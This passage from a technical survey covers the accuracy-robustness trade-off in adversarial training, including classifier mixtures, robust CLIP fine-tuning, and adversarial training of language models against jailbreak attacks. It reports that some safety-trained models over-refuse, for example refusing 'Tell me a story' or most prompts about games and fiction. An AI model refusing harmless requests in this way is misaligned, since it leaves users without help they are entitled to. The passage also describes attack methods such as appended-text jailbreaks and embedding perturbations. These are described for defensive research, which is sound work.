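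### Mixing two classifiers

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their outputs. Let *g*(*x*) be the class probabilities from an accurate but fragile network and *h*(*x*) those from a robust one. The mixture is

$$m(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

with α between 0 and 1. It works when the robust network is more confident on images it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Suppose α = 0.6 and the image shows a deer. On the unchanged image, the robust network wrongly prefers dog, with 0.45 to 0.35, while the accurate network gives deer 0.99. The mixture gives deer 0.61 and is right. Under attack, the accurate network gives dog a probability of 1, but the robust one gives deer 0.90 and dog 0.05. The mixture then gives deer 0.54 and dog 0.43, so it is still right.

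In the worst case, the attacker controls *g* completely and makes it assign all its probability to one wrong class. The mixture still classifies the image correctly if the probability *h* assigns to the correct class exceeds that of every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 in the example. The mixture may misclassify images that the robust network classifies correctly with a smaller margin. A higher α protects more of these images but gives the accurate network less weight.

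*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) adds a small mixing network that adjusts α for each image. *MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no further network training. Before mixing, it applies a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's raw scores that widens the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. In both cases, the robust network has the same architecture as that of Wang, Pang and colleagues and is trained on the same number of generated images. The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as of April 2026, with natural accuracy first.

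| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone (Wang, Pang) | 93.25 / 70.69 | 75.22 / 42.66 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 / 68.06 | 85.21 / 38.72 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 / 69.71 | 83.08 / 41.80 |

MixedNUTS raises natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9 points, a far better trade-off than changing β usually gives. Adaptive smoothing raises natural accuracy by 10.0 points and lowers robust accuracy by 3.9. There is less to gain on CIFAR-10, where the robust network was already accurate.

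Mixtures require running two large networks on every image. They also benefit from outside data, since RobustBench marks them as using extra data, a label it does not give to networks trained only on CIFAR and generated images. Mixtures are also harder to test, and the robust accuracy of MixedNUTS comes from its designers' own adapted version of AutoAttack. A single network can now do about as well. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 is 0.6 points less accurate than MixedNUTS on unchanged images, but its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher.

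### Which gap has shrunk more

The robustness gap on CIFAR-10 can be calculated from the scores alone, but the accuracy drop also depends on the choice of baseline. A fair baseline would be a normally trained network with the same architecture and generated images, but neither Bartoldson and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report one, so the table uses two other baselines. The lower, 94.78%, is RobustBench's normally trained WideResNet-28-10. The higher, 99.5%, is the best normally trained network of any kind in Bunzel's comparison.

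| Network | Year | Drop from 94.78% | Drop from 99.5% | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 2017 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 43.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 2019 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 31.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang) | 2023 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 22.6 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 2024 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| MixedNUTS | 2024 | −0.4 | 4.3 | 25.5 |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu) | 2025 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 20.8 |

The robustness gap has shrunk more than the accuracy drop in percentage points, falling by 23 points from the Madry network to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. But it started larger and is still 20 points wide. In proportion, the accuracy drop has shrunk at least as much. Against the stricter baseline, both have roughly halved for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and for ViT-L/2 the drop has fallen by 70% and the gap by 52%. The negative values show only that the best robust networks now beat an ordinary residual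 network trained without extra images, not that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the gap between natural and robust accuracy has grown, from 34.9 points for the 2020 network of Rice and colleagues (53.83% natural, 18.95% robust) to 38.4 points for ViT-L/2. Both accuracies are at least 25 points higher for ViT-L/2, but natural accuracy rose slightly more than robust accuracy.

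These gains have required a lot of computation. One TRADES training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal step, and Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train a network that sorts small images into ten classes. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the final ViT-L/2 run took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips.

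## Does the trade-off appear in vision-language and language models?

The networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes, but CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, lets the user supply the list. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the encoders on about 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training images labelled with those classes.

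The trade-off also appears in vision-language models. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP averaged 62.0% accuracy over 14 datasets on unchanged images and 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. They then compared several kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on attacked images. Five of them raised robust accuracy to between 21% and 38% and lowered natural accuracy to between 51% and 59%.

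### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied the Madry objective to CLIP almost unchanged. Their method, TeCoA, trains only the image encoder and scores each class by the similarity between the image and the class phrase.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet's class phrases, so it can distort how images relate to every other phrase. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which other systems built on CLIP use. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Here is its loss above the TRADES penalty:

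$$\text{FARE:}\quad \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder being trained and φ_org is a frozen copy of the original. The TRADES and FARE losses both compare the output for an attacked image with the output for the unchanged one. In TRADES, both outputs come from the network being trained, so it can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident on the unchanged image. In FARE, the output for the unchanged image comes from φ_org, so training doesn't change it.

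FARE also has no separate natural loss. It doesn't need one because the allowed changes include *x*′ = *x*, so the loss reaches zero only if the new encoder reproduces the original embedding of every unchanged image. A network that ignores its input has a TRADES penalty of zero but a large FARE loss. The drawback is that FARE has no β, so ε is the only parameter for adjusting the trade-off, as with the Madry objective.

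Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the embedding also keeps its similarity to any phrase *t*, whose embedding is ψ(*t*):

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, its similarity to any phrase changes by at most 0.1. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it still applies when the new encoder is given *x*′ instead of *x*. If an attack can't move the embedding more than 0.5 from the original, it fails on every image where the correct phrase's original similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other phrase's.

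### Zero-shot accuracy before and after

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet for two epochs and tested it on 13 other datasets with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack.

| Model | ε in training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
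| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

When FARE and TeCoA are both trained at 4/255, FARE is better on all three measures, but its natural accuracy is still 12 points below the original CLIP's. On ImageNet, TeCoA at 2/255 raised natural accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%. This gain doesn't show that TeCoA avoids the trade-off, because it learned from ImageNet's labels and the original CLIP did not. A fair baseline would be CLIP with normal fine-tuning on the same labels.

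The loss of natural accuracy also appears in systems that use CLIP as their image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures, scores 74.5% on the VQAv2 question set with the original encoder, and 0% under attack at 4/255. Replacing that encoder with the 4/255 FARE encoder, without retraining LLaVA, lowers the natural score to 68.3% and raises the score under attack to 30.5%.

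Xing and colleagues changed the training data as well as the loss. In their method, AdvFLYP, they attack a million captioned web images in batches and train the encoder to match each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch, as in CLIP's original training with unchanged images. They compared AdvFLYP with earlier methods on a smaller CLIP model, training and testing at 1/255.

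| Method | Natural accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with two penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

PMG-AFT adds a KL penalty to TeCoA that keeps the outputs close to those of the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR adds a penalty on where in the image the model attends. TGA-ZSR comes second under PGD but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack, which is the pattern that gradient masking produces. FARE no longer beats TeCoA here. Its natural accuracy is 8 points higher and its robust accuracy is 11 points lower, which could be a different point on the same trade-off curve. The two comparisons used different attack budgets, and *Calibrating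 Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) treats these as separate conventions, with two attack steps at 1/255 following TeCoA and ten steps at 2/255 following FARE.

AdvFLYP's two penalties affect the trade-off differently. The first, a KL term, compares the output for the attacked image with the output for the unchanged image, much as TRADES does, and with the original CLIP's output. Alone, it raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered natural accuracy by 0.4. The second penalises the same two differences, but in embeddings rather than outputs. It raised natural accuracy by 3.2 points and left robust accuracy unchanged, so it seems to improve the trade-off.

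The choice of training images may matter more than either penalty. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training while pretraining CLIP on diverse data, instead of afterwards. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, matches or beats ordinary CLIP models on unchanged images. By contrast, TeCoA and FARE at 4/255 lower the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, by about 50 and 45 points. *Double Visual Defense* attributes this drop to overfitting to ImageNet, which fits the evidence from CIFAR-10 that more varied images shrink the accuracy drop. However, OpenAI trained its CLIP on a private dataset, so the comparison with that model doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

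Better fine-tuning also reduces the trade-off. *LORE* (2025) reports higher robust and natural accuracy than FARE, especially at large perturbation budgets. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces the short class phrases with richer descriptions. Its ImageNet-trained models are about as robust as PMG-AFT and more than 8 points more accurate on unchanged images.

### Why text makes the attack hard to compute

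For language models, adversarial training usually aims to keep the model refusing harmful requests after an attacker rewords them or adds text. The Madry objective still describes this, but the inner maximisation is much harder. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value by 2 out of 255, but it can't make a similarly small change to the word "deer", because a token can only be replaced with another token. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences to choose from.

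*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that searches over real tokens, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, while its own attack needs 20. The new attack instead shifts the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. Each embedding may move by at most ε in ℓ2 length, usually 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length, so PGD can be used again. Later papers, including *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), still give the computation needed to search over tokens as the reason for this approach.

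In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the model's hidden activations at four layers, each with its own ℓ2 budget, to make a harmful answer more likely. They expected this to target the unwanted behaviour more directly, because deeper layers represent more abstract features.

The perturbations in training therefore differ from the ones a real attacker uses. A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no text, while added text can move the input far outside the ε-ball. Robustness to one kind of attack doesn't imply robustness to the other. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the two kinds of attack, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context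 Learning Theory* (2026) proves a bound on the error of a simplified linear transformer under text attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding budget grows. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both kinds of attack, so it doesn't rely only on robustness transferring from one to the other.

### The term that protects ordinary answers

A model that refuses everything resists every attack, just as a classifier that always gives the same label does. The objective needs something to rule this out. In CAT, one of two methods from Xhonneux and colleagues, it is a third term:

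$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big]$$

In the first part, *y* is a refusal, ŷ is a harmful answer, and δ is the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely. In the second part, which corresponds to the natural loss in TRADES, *y* is a good answer to an ordinary request. CAT uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

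CAT's objective only partly resembles that of TRADES. Both terms in TRADES apply to the same image and favour the same class, whereas CAT's terms apply to different prompts that call for opposite behaviour. A model could satisfy both of CAT's terms by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so any conflict comes from prompts it can't tell apart.

The second method, CAPO, uses no harmless prompts and, like FARE, anchors the model to its original version. It takes the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer in the trained model under attack, and subtracts the same log-odds in the original model without an attack. The loss is the squared distance between this difference and a target of 1/(2β), so it also penalises overshooting. At β = 0.25 the target is 2, a 7.4-fold shift in the odds. A smaller β requires a larger change, the reverse of TRADES. As Xhonneux and colleagues raised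 β to 0.5, robustness fell and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from about 25% to 38%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a KL penalty on harmless prompts. This penalty compares two models' outputs on the same prompt, whereas the TRADES penalty compares a single model's outputs on a clean input and its adversarial version.

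### What the training costs

Xhonneux and colleagues measured ordinary performance using MMLU, MT-Bench (which scores open-ended answers out of 10), and 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in the training data. The last column gives the success rate of an automated attack that appends text to 40 harmful requests.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Attack success |
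|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% |

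MMLU scores fall by 2 to 4 points under CAT and CAPO, and MT-Bench scores fall more noticeably. Benchmark accuracy isn't enough to judge these models, however. The R2D2 model has the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr models in the table, yet it refuses more than half of the harmless requests. MMLU misses this because the test is usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, and the model refuses mostly when the template is present. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, so the model apparently learned to treat commands as a sign of harm.

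*CHASE* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained against prompts from an attacker that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model answered over 60% of prompts in factual categories but only 24% of those with figurative language, and it refused most prompts involving games or stories. *CHASE* attributes these refusals to a rule the model learned from the attacks, since attackers often use fictional framings. Refusals alone don't show how robust a model is. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 models (*r* = −0.03), so the useful comparison is between the same model before and after training.

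Even that comparison mixes the effect of the attacks with the effect of further training. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained with the CAPO loss without perturbation, and this run is the counterpart of a normally trained baseline. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Model | Perturbation in training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Attack success |
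|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | −0.1 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Embeddings | −1.4 | −4.4 | −52.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | −4.1 | −5.9 | +2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Embeddings | −2.2 | −5.3 | −25.0 |

Perturbing the embeddings during training lowers Gemma-2B's ARC-Challenge score by 15 points compared with the same training without perturbation. Phi-3-mini's score also drops, but the whole drop comes from the fine-tuning and none from the perturbation. Results from two small models are not enough to show which case is typical.

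Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar baseline for Llama-3-8B and measured a small loss in performance from adversarial training. Ordinary refusal training left MMLU at 63.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks to the training lowered it to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% before. The highest success rate among six test attacks fell from 48.8% for the original model to 14.3% with refusal training and 6.8% with adversarial training added.

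### Where the analogy with natural accuracy fails

These before-and-after differences correspond to the accuracy drop in image classifiers. The robustness gap compares scores on the same images with and without an attack. It has no counterpart here because MMLU questions and harmful requests are different prompts with different measures of success.

There is also no agreed value of ε. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values. Xhonneux and colleagues associate a larger ε with more robustness in their main text but with less in their appendix. Image budgets are meant to keep perturbations small enough to preserve the correct label, but a small change to text may change the correct response. For example, changing two words of "Tell me how to kill a Linux process", one of the 40 harmless requests, could make refusal the right response.

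There is also usually no single correct answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) accepts either a refusal or a safe alternative as a response to a harmful request, while CAT trains the model towards one fixed refusal sentence. According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests, even if it never learned to recover once a harmful answer has begun.

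The tests of the worst case are weaker too. AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an input if any of its attacks succeeds, but the language-model papers only report each attack's success rate separately. The highest single rate can therefore understate the vulnerability. For the Llama-3-8B model trained with latent attacks, the best of the six attacks succeeded on 6.8% of requests and the six rates add up to 11.0%, so the share vulnerable to at least one attack lies between those two figures. Grading errors can instead overstate the vulnerability. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader marked as successful had failed.
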